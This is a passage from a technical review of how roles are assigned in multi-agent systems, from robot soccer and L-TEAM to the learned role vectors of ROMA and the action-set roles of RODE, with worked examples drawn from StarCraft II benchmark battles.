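| Flexible positions only | 26 | 6 | 6 | 157–87 |
| Set plays only | 28 | 5 | 5 | 187–108 |

Flexible positions clearly helped. However, players with flexible positions could adjust to the ball as well as swap positions, and the experiment did not separate the two effects, so it is better evidence against rigid roles than for reassigning them. Set plays, the most thoroughly scripted part of the design, helped at least as much as flexibility did. Even in set plays, the design does not fix which player takes which place. For a corner kick, the players fill the places in whichever way requires the least movement from their home positions.

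The evidence for changing formation is weaker. Stone and Veloso played six formations against one another, with 24 games for each pair. In 120 games each, 8-2-0 scored 156 goals and conceded 96, while 3-3-4 scored 308 and conceded 267. These results support using 8-2-0 to defend a lead, because its games had few goals, and 3-3-4 when behind. They don't give a clear reason to start in 4-4-2, which lost to 3-3-4 by 51 goals to 57. More importantly, the experiments included no games between a team that changed formation during play and one that kept the same formation.

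At RoboCup-97, CMUnited-97 finished fourth of 29 teams. Stone and Veloso also entered a second team, FCMellon, which lacked flexible positions, swaps and set plays but was otherwise the same. FCMellon won its first four games by a combined 49–4 and then lost 6–0 to CMUnited-97.

In the semi-final, the team faced AT-Humboldt, which had found that a player could keep accelerating the ball by kicking it around itself, because the simulator set no maximum speed. Stone and Veloso had watched the earlier games and rewrote the locker-room agreement so that their team would start defensively. It lost 6–0, though AT-Humboldt scored more against every other team. Near the end, the players switched to 3-3-4 because they were losing, and Stone and Veloso suspect that this made the defeat heavier. The players could not adapt to the unusual opponent during the game as Stone and Veloso had done beforehand,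 because their rule for switching took account of the score and the time but not of shots that nobody could stop.

During a game, the players chose the formation and who filled each position, but the designers had decided beforehand which positions existed, what each one involved and when a change was allowed. Cernuzzi and Zambonelli later suggested something similar for agent systems in general, with designers or agents choosing from a catalogue of organisations, but warned that nobody can predict every situation the catalogue must cover.

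In the ROMA paper, Wang and colleagues cite the soccer work among frameworks that predefine each role's responsibilities, and they say this prevents a system from being dynamic and adaptive. The responsibilities were predefined, but the players still adapted to the ball, the score and one another. Stone and Veloso wrote their paper partly to answer the claim that predetermined team actions are inflexible.

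The players could swap roles easily because they were identical and any of them could play any position. However, robots that can swap roles may keep exchanging them back and forth. McMillen and Veloso (2006) designed a later method for assigning roles on real four-legged robots, partly to resist this oscillation.

### Learning which role to take

Stone and Veloso wrote the rules for taking a role by hand. In *Learning Organizational Roles in a Heterogeneous Multi-agent System* (1996), Prasad, Lesser and Lander had agents learn such rules instead. A journal version, *Learning Organizational Roles for Negotiated Search in a Multiagent System*, followed in 1998.

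Their agents design steam condensers. Six of the seven are each responsible for one part: the pump, heat exchanger, motor, belt drive, shaft or platform. The seventh checks the design's frequency. They place partial designs in a shared memory, where an agent can take one of three roles towards a design: initiating, extending or criticising it. If an agent finds that a design breaks one of the agent's own limits, it can tell the others about that limit so that they can avoid the same conflict later.

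The choice of which agent starts a design affects how quickly the agents agree. Suppose that agent A can accept only a few designs, most of which also suit agent B, while B can accept many designs, most of which A would reject. They will agree sooner if A initiates and B extends. In the condenser, the pump agent resembles A. Its flow rate and pressure must fit together, but it cannot communicate this relationship to the other agents because agents can send only simple numerical limits. If the pump agent initiates the design, the design satisfies the relationship from the start.

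In the original system, TEAM, only the pump and heat exchanger agents could initiate a design, and only when there was no partial design to extend. In the learning version, L-TEAM, four agents learned whether to initiate or extend. Each one classified its situation by three features: whether any agent had recently received a new limit, whether any had recently lowered its standards, and which phase the search had reached. For every combination of situation and role, the agent kept an estimate of the final design's value (U), an estimate of the probability of finishing a design (P), and a third number called potential. It rated the role as follows:

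`rating = U × P + potential`

A role scores higher on potential when it causes a conflict that leads agents to exchange information. The current design may fail, but the agents learn more about one another's limits.

After each search, the agent moved its estimates for the roles it had taken a little towards the result:

`new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)`

The learning rate α was 0.1 for U and P and 0.01 for potential. If P was 0.5, a success raised it to 0.55 and a failure lowered it to 0.45. During training, the agents chose roles at random, with higher-rated roles more likely. After training, they always took the role with the highest rating.

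Prasad and colleagues trained L-TEAM on 150 random sets of requirements and tested both systems on 100 others, across an easier and a harder range. They also trained a version that ignored the situation. Each agent gets one turn per cycle, so the number of cycles measures how long the agents searched.

| System | Cost, easier range | Cycles | Cost, harder range | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEAM (hand-coded) | 5,770.6 | 13.0 | 17,704.7 | 15.0 |
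| L-TEAM, ignoring the situation | 5,616.2 | 15.0 | 17,679.0 | 21.0 |
| L-TEAM, using the situation | 5,603.2 | 13.5 | 17,353.8 | 15.0 |

The full version of L-TEAM produced designs about 3% cheaper in the easier range and 2% cheaper in the harder one, both statistically significant differences. In an earlier report with the same title, Prasad, Lesser and Lander (1995) called a 3.2% saving a big win because a manufacturer might mass-produce the design. They also suspected that the designs were already close to optimal, leaving little room for improvement.

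The version that ignored the situation learned one fixed arrangement, in which the pump agent initiates designs and the others extend them. In the easier range, this arrangement produced over 90% of the saving. A designer could have written it in one line, but would have had to know it was the right one. In the harder range, it saved almost nothing, and the agents did better when they changed roles with the situation. The comparison slightly favours L-TEAM because its motor agent could initiate designs and TEAM's could not.

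L-TEAM also depended on its designers' knowledge. They chose the roles, the situation features and the events that earned potential, which they admit takes "a certain understanding of the system". When they removed potential from the ratings, the average cost in the harder range rose to 18,105.6, higher than with the hand-coded roles. In the 1995 experiments, agents that updated their view of the situation only every third cycle did no better than agents that ignored it. This would be a serious weakness in soccer, where players often have outdated information.

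In L-TEAM, agents learned when to initiate a design, but training did not change what initiating one involved. In ROMA, which Victor Lesser later co-authored, training also shapes what a role contains.

### Leaving the organisation to emerge

ADELFE is an agent-oriented method for systems whose overall behaviour is supposed to emerge from local adjustments between agents rather than being specified directly. The designer specifies how each agent should cooperate with those around it, including what to do when cooperation breaks down, for example because an agent receives a request it cannot handle. Morandini's sketch of reviewer assignment worked this way, with no agent responsible for assigning papers.

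This reverses the order of work in Gaia, where the designer begins with the organisation and derives the agents from it. An ADELFE designer needs to know less about the best division of labour, but has to find local rules that lead to the right overall result. In *On Engineering and Emergence* (2006), Fromm argues that no formal procedure exists for finding such rules. As a general solution, he proposes the ordinary scientific method, in which engineers form hypotheses about a system and test them in experiments. He counts ADELFE among the few methods that claim to support emergent behaviour, but writes that it "remains to be shown" whether designers can produce interesting new forms of emergent behaviour that way.

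In the RODE paper, Wang and colleagues cite a 2014 handbook chapter on ADELFE as an example of work that predefines "the task decomposition and roles", and the ROMA paper cites it for much the same purpose. This is misleading, because ADELFE is meant to avoid fixing how the agents will divide the overall task. Designers using ADELFE do need prior knowledge to write each kind of agent's behaviour in advance. Fromm's objection that designers may not get the behaviour they want would be fairer.

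The citation of Lhaksmana, Murakami and Ishida's 2018 article on role-based modelling is more accurate. The ROMA paper lists the article as an example of predefined responsibilities, and both papers also cite it for the general claim that earlier methods predefine roles. In the article's approach, designers do write the roles, but they also write a model of the possible transitions between them. Agents adopt and release roles at run time according to that model, much as the soccer players do.

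However, the article is a poor example of a system that cannot adapt, because adaptation was the purpose of the research. An earlier paper, *Role Modeling for Adaptive Multiagent Systems Engineering* (Lhaksmana, Murakami and Ishida, 2013), starts from the need for systems that can organise themselves in "highly dynamic and uncertain" environments. Wang and colleagues describe ROMA's intended environments in almost the same words.

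## ROMA and roles learned as vectors

ROMA's designers, unlike L-TEAM's, write no roles. Each agent's role is a vector, a short list of numbers that affects how the agent chooses its actions. Training determines which vectors the agents use and how those vectors affect their actions. Wang and colleagues describe ROMA as a first attempt to learn roles with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with several layers. In the RODE paper, they acknowledge that other researchers had used statistical inference to learn roles in 2010.

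### One task, many partial views

ROMA is for tasks that fit a standard model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its own actions, and "partially observable" that it sees only part of what is going on. In a Markov process, the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' actions, not on earlier events. The full definition has nine parts, `G = ⟨I, S, A, P, R, Ω, O, n, γ⟩`:

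| Symbol | Meaning | In a battle between 10 marines and 11 enemies |
|---|---|---|
| `I`, `n` | The agents and their number | The 10 marines |
| `S` | The possible states of the world | All combinations of position and health for the 21 soldiers |
| `A` | The actions open to an agent | Move in one of four directions, stop, do nothing, or attack one of 11 enemies (17 in all) |
| `P` | The probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions | The game's rules for movement and damage |
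| `R` | The reward, which all agents share | Points for damage, kills and victory |
| `Ω`, `O` | The possible observations, and the function that gives each agent its own | Whatever is within a marine's range of sight |
| `γ` | The discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less | 0.99 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. An agent chooses its actions based on its history τ, which is everything it has observed and done so far.

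Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use information that the agents will not have later. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's history, but each trained agent acts using only its own history. Similarly, the robot soccer players could share everything before the game but very little during it.

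### Combining the agents' values

ROMA extends an earlier algorithm, QMIX. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present QMIX as a compromise between two ways of learning Q-values, which estimate the total discounted reward that will follow an action. If each agent learns its own Q-values separately, the agent's surroundings keep changing in ways it cannot explain, because its teammates are learning too. If one network learns values for the whole team, it has to deal with 17¹⁰ (about two trillion) joint actions in the battle above and offers no obvious way for an individual marine to choose its own action.

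In QMIX, each agent has a network that gives a value `Q_i` to each of its own actions. A mixing network then combines the values of the chosen actions into one value for the team, `Q_tot`. The combination has to satisfy this condition:

`∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0` for every agent i

In QMIX, raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. The best joint action therefore consists of each agent's own best action, so each of the ten marines needs to compare only 17 values. QMIX ensures this by keeping the mixing network's weights at zero or above. Another network, called a hypernetwork, produces these weights from the full state, so the values can combine differently in different situations. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network.

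The networks learn by reducing the temporal-difference loss, which compares the current estimate with a slightly better informed one:

`L_TD = [r + γ × (best Q_tot in the next state) − Q_tot now]²`

If the team receives a reward of 2 and the best value in the next state is 10, the target is 2 + 0.99 × 10 = 11.9. A current estimate of 9 is 2.9 too low, and the loss is 8.41.

QMIX cannot represent every task. Suppose two agents each choose A or B. The team gets 8 if both choose B, 1 if they choose differently, and 0 if both choose A. B is better for each agent whatever the other does, and QMIX can represent the payoffs exactly. An older method that adds the agents' values cannot, because if the other payoffs are 0, 1 and 1, the payoff when both choose B would have to be 2. But if the team instead gets 2 when both choose A, an agent should choose A whenever its partner does, and neither method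 can represent that. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, QMIX may therefore be inaccurate on some problems. ROMA shares this weakness, although Wang and colleagues write that another mixing method could easily replace QMIX's.

### Battles in StarCraft II

The ROMA experiments use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) introduced this benchmark in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* because most researchers in the field were testing their algorithms on their own toy problems, which made progress hard to measure. SMAC uses only the combat from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players also gather resources and build armies. A separate agent controls each soldier on one side, and the game's scripted program controls the enemy.

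An agent can see soldiers up to 9 units away but can shoot only those within 6, so it has to move closer before it can fire at the rest. It cannot tell whether a teammate out of sight is far away or dead. The agents share rewards for damage, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning, all scaled so that a perfect battle earns about 20. A battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat. Training pauses every 10,000 steps for 32 test battles, and the fraction the team wins is the main measure of success.

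The soldiers have to coordinate to win. They do better when they concentrate their fire on one enemy, but they waste shots if they all keep firing at an enemy that is about to die. *SMACv2* (2022), which introduces a revised version of the benchmark, divides the 14 original scenarios into those with equal armies, those with a larger enemy army, and those that require a particular trick. In one scenario that requires a trick, six soldiers have to block a narrow corridor to keep 24 enemies from surrounding them.

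Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a hand-written rule that has the whole team attack the nearest enemy until it dies, then move on to the next. The rule won 90% of battles on one of the easiest maps, but only 12% with ten marines against eleven, where QMIX won 97%. These results show that a crude script is not enough, but they are little evidence for or against designed roles, because the script has none.

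### From an observation to a policy

Agents trained with QMIX often share a single network. In ROMA, they share most of it, but the last layer depends on the agent's role. At each step, an agent goes through the following procedure:

1. The agent's current observation goes into a network called the role encoder. The encoder produces the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, in three dimensions.
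2. The agent draws a vector of three numbers from this distribution. This vector is its role for the moment.
3. Another network, the role decoder, turns the vector into the weights of the last layer of the agent's own network.
4. The agent's network gives each action a value, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest value. During training it sometimes picks one at random in order to explore.

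In symbols, with `f` for the encoder and `g` for the decoder:

```
(μ, σ) = f(o)        mean and spread, from the observation o
ρ ~ N(μ, σ)          draw a role vector ρ
θ = g(ρ)             weights of the agent's last layer
```

The second-to-last layer produces 64 numbers that summarise the agent's history. In the battle against eleven enemies, the decoder must therefore turn the three numbers of the role vector into 64 × 17 = 1,088 weights, not counting any constants. Two marines with nearly the same role vector get nearly the same last layer, so what one learns also improves the other's choices.

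Wang and colleagues want roles to be dynamic, identifiable and specialised. The procedure makes them dynamic, since a new observation can produce a new role. To get the other two properties, they add two terms, called regularisers, to the loss:

`L = L_TD + 0.0001 × L_I + 0.01 × L_D`

`L_I` is meant to make roles identifiable, and `L_D` is meant to make them specialised. The two small weights were chosen by searching over possible values and stay the same on every map.

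### Tying a role to behaviour over time

An agent's observation changes at every step, so its role could too, which would make both the policy and training unstable. `L_I` is meant to prevent this by connecting an agent's role with its behaviour over a longer period.

The connection is in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Wang and colleagues set out to maximise the mutual information between an agent's role and its history, given its current observation. They cannot calculate this directly, so they train a third network, the trajectory encoder, to predict the role from the history. The loss measures how far its prediction `q` is from the role encoder's distribution `p`:

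`L_I = average of KL( p(ρ | o) ‖ q(ρ | τ, o) )`

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. For two one-dimensional bell curves with the same variance, it equals the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. As an invented example, suppose the variance is 0.1 and the role inferred from the history is centered on 0.5. If the encoder gives 0.7, the divergence is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. If it gives 1.5, the divergence is 1 / 0.2 = 5, so a large change of role is penalized much more than a small one.

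The derivation has a gap, however. The role encoder uses only the current observation, so once that observation is known, the agent's history adds no information about its role, as the paper's appendix notes. Strictly speaking, the mutual information is then always zero, and training cannot increase it. A trajectory encoder that received the current observation could reduce the loss to zero by copying the role encoder. The loss can still be useful if the trajectory encoder has to rely on the past, and the appendix lists only a summary of the history as that encoder's input. `L_I` is therefore easier to justify as a penalty for abrupt changes than as a way of maximising mutual information.

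### Sharing a role or behaving differently

Even with stable roles, two agents could do the same job under unrelated vectors. They would then learn the job separately, which is the waste that roles are meant to avoid. `L_D` therefore encourages each pair of agents either to have similar roles or to behave differently. If it rewarded all agents for having similar roles, the whole team would end up with one policy.

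For every pair, ROMA estimates `I`, which is high when one agent's role fits the other agent's behaviour. Another trained network estimates `d`, the difference between the two agents' behaviour. ROMA rescales both to lie between 0 and 1 and calculates:

`L_D = ‖D‖ − sum over all pairs of min(I + d, 1)`

`‖D‖` is the square root of the sum of all the squared `d` values. It makes differences costly, so the team does not develop more roles than it needs. The sum lowers the loss when `I` and `d` together reach 1, but there is no further gain above 1. (In the paper's final formula, the estimate of `I` lacks a logarithm that the derivation includes.)

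In the earlier example of three robots that supply an office with tea and mail, each robot now has a role vector of two numbers. All the numbers below are invented. The sum counts each pair of robots twice, once in each direction, so it can be at most 6.

| Case | Role vectors of robots 1, 2 and 3 | I + d for robots 1 and 2 | I + d for each of the other pairs | L_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Robots 1 and 2 make tea with similar roles, and robot 3 brings the mail | (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 1.81 − 6.0 = −4.19 |
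| B. Robot 2 still makes tea, but its role vector has moved away | (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, −0.5), (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 1.81 − 4.4 = −2.59 |
| C. Robot 2 keeps the new vector and starts watering the plants | (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, −0.5), (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 2.20 − 6.0 = −3.80 |

Case B has the highest loss of the three because robots 1 and 2 do the same work but have different roles. Training can lower the loss by bringing their vectors back together, as in case A, or by giving robot 2 different work, as in case C. Case A has a lower loss than case C because it needs only two roles.

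The example also shows two weaknesses in the formula. First, `L_D` doesn't measure whether anybody gets mail. If all three robots made tea under one role, with every `I` at 0.9 and every `d` at 0.1, `L_D` would fall to −5.76, the lowest value so far, so the reward has to make a second role worthwhile. The rescaling may also help stop all the roles from merging, since some pair will always have the lowest score. Second, `d` is the output of a network still in training. If this network began to rate two tea makers as different, the score for case B would improve just as much, even if robot 2 didn't change its behaviour.

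The network's ratings were sensible on at least one map, where Wang and colleagues found an average `d` of about 0.96 between soldiers of different types and 0.08 between soldiers of the same type.

### Results on nine maps

Wang and colleagues tested ROMA on six existing maps and three new ones they designed to include more agents. The last column shows how often QMIX won in the benchmark paper by Samvelyan and colleagues.

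| Map | Learning team | Enemy | QMIX in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | The same | 99% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | 70% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 8 Marines | 9 Marines | Not listed |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | 97% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | 49% |
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac (a healer), 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | 69% |
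| 6z4b | 6 Zerglings, 4 Banelings (which explode) | The same | New map |
| 6s4z_vs_10b30z | 6 Stalkers, 4 Zealots | 10 Banelings, 30 Zerglings | New map |
| 10z5b_vs_2z3s | 10 Zerglings, 5 Banelings | 2 Zealots, 3 Stalkers | New map |

Wang and colleagues compared ROMA with QMIX and four other learning algorithms, running each experiment five times from different random starting points. They report that ROMA performed substantially better than any of the others, both in teams of identical soldiers and in mixed teams. The paper presents the win rates as learning curves, without a table of final values.

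These curves cannot be compared with the percentages above. In the notes to their code, Wang and colleagues say they used an old version of SMAC for ROMA and the methods compared with it, and that results differ in the latest version. WhiRL, the research group behind the benchmark, also warns in the *SMAC* documentation that performance is not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II. ROMA and the other methods were tested on the same version, so their ranking is more informative than any single win rate. But rankings can also depend on implementation details. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), QMIX beat several of its later variants once they all used the same implementation details.

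The choice of maps favoured ROMA in one respect. Wang and colleagues used two of SMAC's five "super hard" scenarios, 27m_vs_30m and MMM2, which are the only two on which QMIX had made real progress in the benchmark paper. On the other three, QMIX won at most 3% of battles, and a team has to explore much more to find a winning strategy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their later RODE paper that ROMA learns inefficiently on such tasks.

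The ablations, which remove parts of the system to find out what each contributes, are better evidence about roles. Wang and colleagues ran them on MMM2, 10m_vs_11m and the 15-agent map 10z5b_vs_2z3s. Giving agents a role vector was not enough by itself. Without either regulariser, ROMA did worse than plain QMIX on two of the three maps and never won on MMM2. Adding `L_I` alone made training steadier but improved results only slightly, while `L_D` accounted for most of the improvement.

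ROMA's gain did not come from larger networks, since a version of QMIX with about as many parameters did not match it. Another version of QMIX, in which every agent had its own network, learned more slowly than ordinary QMIX. Sharing part of what they learn apparently suits these teams better than sharing everything or nothing. Wang and colleagues report that the gap between ROMA and the reduced versions is wider with more than ten agents, but only one of the three maps has that many, so this is weak evidence about large teams in general.

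### From position to health

Wang and colleagues examined what the roles represented by plotting the agents' vectors at several moments of a battle between ten marines and eleven. At the first step, marines in similar positions had similar roles as the team formed an arc, which lets as many marines as possible fire at the enemy's front line. By step 8, the vectors were grouped by remaining health. The healthiest marines had roles far from everyone else's and moved forward to draw fire, while the others shot from further back. At step 19, both health and position mattered, and some marines with different roles took turns firing. The vectors of dead marines formed a separate group.

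This is good evidence that a learned role can change during a battle, because all the marines are of the same type and nobody told them to protect the wounded. But it comes from a single battle, and the researchers chose which moments to show. They could have tested their interpretation by giving a healthy marine an injured marine's role vector and seeing whether it retreated, but the paper reports no such test.

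The roles learned on MMM2 are less surprising, because they largely match the types of soldier that the game's designers had already created. At the start of training they were random. After 6 million steps, the healer's role was clearly different from the rest and the team had begun to win. By 10 million steps, Marines and Marauders had separate roles too, and the win rate was levelling off. Wang and colleagues conclude that the specialised roles were indispensable. The timing fits that conclusion, but a person writing roles for this team would probably have started with the same three.

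On two of the new maps, the division of labour was less obvious. In 6s4z_vs_10b30z, two Zealots went forward one at a time to set off the enemy's Banelings, while the rest of the team waited out of range of the explosions. In 6z4b, four Zerglings hid until the explosions were over and then killed the surviving enemies. A designer would have needed to know the game well to think of either plan.

Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025), in *R3DM*, credit ROMA as the first work to learn a space of role vectors from observations and histories. But they point out that agents with similar observations tend to get similar roles, even when they should behave differently. For example, two drones that start side by side may both fly to the same fire and leave another one burning. R3DM therefore also rewards agents whose roles lead to different behaviour in future. *CORD* (2025) raises the separate problem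 that ROMA's roles serve a fixed team and may not suit unfamiliar teammates.

### What is left of a role?

A ROMA vector has few counterparts to the entries in the role schema that Wooldridge and colleagues designed for Gaia:

| Part of a Gaia role | Nearest counterpart in ROMA |
|---|---|
| Name and description | A researcher's interpretation after training, such as "protects injured marines" |
| Liveness responsibility | None for the role; every agent receives the same reward |
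| Safety responsibility | None |
| Permissions | Whatever the game lets that type of soldier see and do, regardless of its role vector |
| Protocols | None, since the agents exchange no messages |

The vector fits the broad definition of a role as a pattern of behaviour that an agent can take on. Different marines can take on the same pattern, and one marine can switch between patterns. But the vector contains no duty. If a researcher describes a healthy marine's role as protecting the injured ones and it runs away from them, the researcher was wrong about what the vector meant, and the marine has not broken any rule. Learned roles are therefore hard to use where somebody has to know in advance what an agent will never do.

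ROMA learns all three decisions about roles in training. It represents roles as vectors in a continuous space rather than as a list, and these vectors may or may not form clear groups. The decoder determines what each vector does, and the encoder determines which agent gets it. Both networks stay fixed after training, so a ROMA team adapts during a battle much as Stone and Veloso's soccer players did during a game, by applying rules set beforehand. ROMA learned its rules in training, whereas programmers wrote the ones the soccer players used.

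ROMA answers only part of the objection to predefined roles. It shows that agents can develop useful roles when no designer knows which ones to write. Its experiments measure each team's success only on the map where it trained, so they do not test whether those roles suit a changed task.

### What the designer still decides

Wang and colleagues did not write any roles, but they or the benchmark's designers settled the following before training began:

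- the reward for damage, kills and victory
- what each agent can observe and which actions it can take
- the structure and size of the networks, including the three numbers in a role vector
- the use of a Gaussian distribution that depends on the current observation
- both regularisers, their weights and the cap of 1 in `L_D`
- the number and types of soldier on each map

Most of this is knowledge about learning rather than warfare, which is why the same settings worked on nine maps. The reward is an exception, because someone has to express success as a number. That is easy for a battle but much harder for a conference, where the chair wants good papers and fair reviews. ROMA also needs an environment where its agents can fail safely while they learn. On MMM2, they needed about 10 million steps of simulated fighting before their roles settled, and no conference could give its reviewers that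 much practice on real papers.

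## RODE and roles learned as sets of actions

In RODE, a role is a short list of permitted actions and a policy for choosing among them. Wang and colleagues developed RODE for the maps on which ROMA learns inefficiently because its agents search all their actions at once. A role that rules out most actions leaves an agent less to explore. Their example is football, where an attacking player without the ball only needs to learn how to move or sprint.

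### From the effects of actions to roles

No designer writes the lists of permitted actions. RODE produces them, and the policies, in four steps:

1. The agents play for 50,000 steps. A network called the action encoder turns each action into a vector of 20 numbers. A second network takes this vector, along with the agent's observation and the other agents' actions, and predicts the agent's next observation and the team's reward. Both networks learn from the same prediction errors, so actions with similar effects get similar vectors.
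2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into k groups of near neighbours. Each group becomes the action set of one role. An action that fits no group goes into all of them, so that every role has more than one action.
3. A network called the role selector learns to give each agent a role, based on that agent's own history. On most maps it chooses again every five steps.
4. Each role's policy learns which of the permitted actions to take. All agents with the same role share its policy.

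The last two steps run together for the rest of training, which usually lasts about 2 million steps. The prediction error in the first step is:

```
error = sum over agents of
        (predicted − actual next observation)²
        + 10 × (predicted − actual reward)²
```

On the SMAC map called corridor, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, so each Zealot has 30 actions: 24 attacks, four moves, stopping and doing nothing. The vectors RODE learns for these actions form three clear groups. One contains the attacks, one the moves north and east, which lead towards the enemy, and one the moves south and west, which lead away. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the enemy has two types of soldier, attacks on Stalkers and attacks on Zealots form separate groups.

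The selector and the policies both use these vectors to estimate values:

```
vector of a role:     z_ρ = average of z_a over the actions a in role ρ
value of a role:      Q(τ, ρ) = u(τ) · z_ρ
value of an action:   Q(τ, a) = v(τ) · z_a
```

Here τ is the agent's history, and u and v are vectors that the selector and the role's policy compute from it. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. In an invented example, a role contains two attacks with vectors (1.0, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4). The role's vector is their average, (0.9, 0.3). If the selector computes u = (2, 1), the role has a value of 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1. A retreating role with the vector (−0.5, 0.8) has a value of −0.2, so the selector chooses the attacking role. If that role's policy then computes v = (1, 2), the two attacks have values of 1.4 and 1.6, and the agent chooses the second.

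Like QMIX, RODE uses mixing networks to combine the agents' values into one for the team, with one network for roles and another for actions. The role selector learns from the total reward the team collects while a role lasts, so it can favour a role that brings reward only after several steps.

### A role without a duty

Formally, Wang and colleagues define a role as a pair, a sub-task and a policy:

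`ρ_j = ⟨g_j, π_j⟩`, where `g_j = ⟨I_j, S, A_j, P, R, Ω_j, O, γ⟩`

The sub-task has nearly the same parts as the Dec-POMDP that describes the whole battle. Three of them are specific to the role: the agents that hold it (`I_j`), the actions it allows (`A_j`) and the observations that go with it (`Ω_j`). Each agent has exactly one role at a time. The roles' action sets may overlap, and together they must include every action.

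All agents share the team reward `R`, so an agent in a retreating role works for the same reward as one that attacks. In Gaia's terms, the role has something like permissions but no responsibilities of its own. These permissions are stricter than anything in ROMA, since an agent cannot take an action outside its role's set. If that set contains no attacks, an engineer can know that the agent will not attack during the next five steps. The guarantee is weak because the selector can then give the agent another role, and the roles together allow every action.

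In RODE, too, the number, content and assignment of roles are decided in different ways. Wang and colleagues set the number by hand: two if there is a single enemy, three if the enemies are all of one type, and five if they are mixed. They note that a more advanced clustering method could make this choice unnecessary. Training determines each role's set of actions, but the sets are fixed after the first 50,000 steps, about 2.5% of a typical run. The agents have barely learned to fight by then, so an action whose usefulness shows only in skilled play could end up permanently in the wrong set. Only the assignment of roles continues to change during a battle.

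### What a smaller set of actions saves and costs

If every role allows only four of ten actions, five agents have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint actions instead of 100,000, about 98 times fewer.

This leaves out the choice of roles. Suppose there are three roles of four actions each, with one action shared by all three and the other nine divided equally among them. Five agents can be given roles in 3⁵ = 243 ways, so there are 243 × 1,024 = 248,832 combinations of roles and actions, more than the 100,000 joint actions available without roles. Roles reduce the number of possibilities only because agents keep them for more than one step. Over five steps, unrestricted agents have 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ possible sequences of joint actions. If they choose roles once at the beginning, they have 243 × 1,024⁵, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁷, which is roughly 37 million times fewer.

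These figures describe how much there is to explore, not how much an agent must calculate, since a QMIX agent only compares its own ten values. The effect on exploration can be large. On the corridor map, before any enemy is in range, a Zealot can move in four directions or stop. If it acts at random, the chance that it moves only north or east for five steps is (2/5)⁵, about 1%. In a role that contains only those two moves, it is certain to do so, and a selector that picks at random among three roles will choose that role a third of the time.

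Keeping a role for several steps hurts an agent when the best action lies outside that role. For example, a soldier with 20 health points might receive an attacking role for five steps, at a moment when attacking is right. After the first step it comes under fire and loses 6 points a step. Retreating is now worth 9 and its best attack only 5, but it has to attack for four more steps. It would lose 24 points in that time, so it dies before it can change roles. Choosing roles more often would shorten the wait but also give up some of the saving. Wang and colleagues found that the interval between role choices made a significant difference on the four maps where they varied it, and that five or seven steps usually worked well.

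A designer who gave each role four of the ten actions would also reduce the joint actions to 1,024, and agents would have the same problem whenever the designer left out an action they needed. The bookshop designed with Prometheus had this problem when a customer offered it second-hand books and no agent had a plan for buying them. Learned action sets improve on designed ones only if they contain better actions than a designer would have chosen.

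### Ten maps out of fourteen

Wang and colleagues tested RODE on all 14 SMAC maps against five other learning algorithms, including QMIX and ROMA, with eight runs per map. After 2 million steps, RODE had the highest median win rate on ten maps by at least 1/32, or one test battle. The ten include all nine maps that the benchmark classes as hard or super hard. Its lead was largest on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor and 6h_vs_8z, which require the most exploration. On the easy maps it usually needed more training than the other algorithms, probably because a team can win there by walking up to the enemy and fighting.

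On the corridor map, other algorithms learned to damage the enemy for the reward without first getting into a good position. The RODE team began by moving to the edge of the map. One Zealot drew most of the Zerglings away and died, while the other five fought the rest. The five then alternated between attacking and retreating to lure the remaining enemies over in small groups.

To find out which part of RODE was responsible, Wang and colleagues changed one component at a time on the three hardest maps:

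| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary networks in place of the action vectors when choosing roles and actions | Close to full RODE |
| Every role allows all actions | Much worse than full RODE |
| Every role allows all actions, and ordinary networks | About the same as QMIX |
| Every role allows a random set of actions | No better than QMIX |

Choosing a role before an action does little by itself. Restricting each role to a set of actions helps only when those actions belong together. The comparison is good evidence for this because all the versions share the rest of their code. It also shows how much performance depends on the content of a role, which a designer using Gaia or Prometheus would write by hand.

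The RODE paper lacks an obvious comparison with a version that uses hand-written action sets. A person could write "attack", "approach" and "retreat" sets for the corridor map in a minute, and separating attacks on the two enemy types in 3s5z_vs_3s6z would not take much longer. If these sets did as well as the learned ones, RODE's results would be evidence for using roles in general rather than for learning them. Hand-written sets might do worse, since the encoder may pick up effects that a person would miss on maps where the actions divide less neatly.

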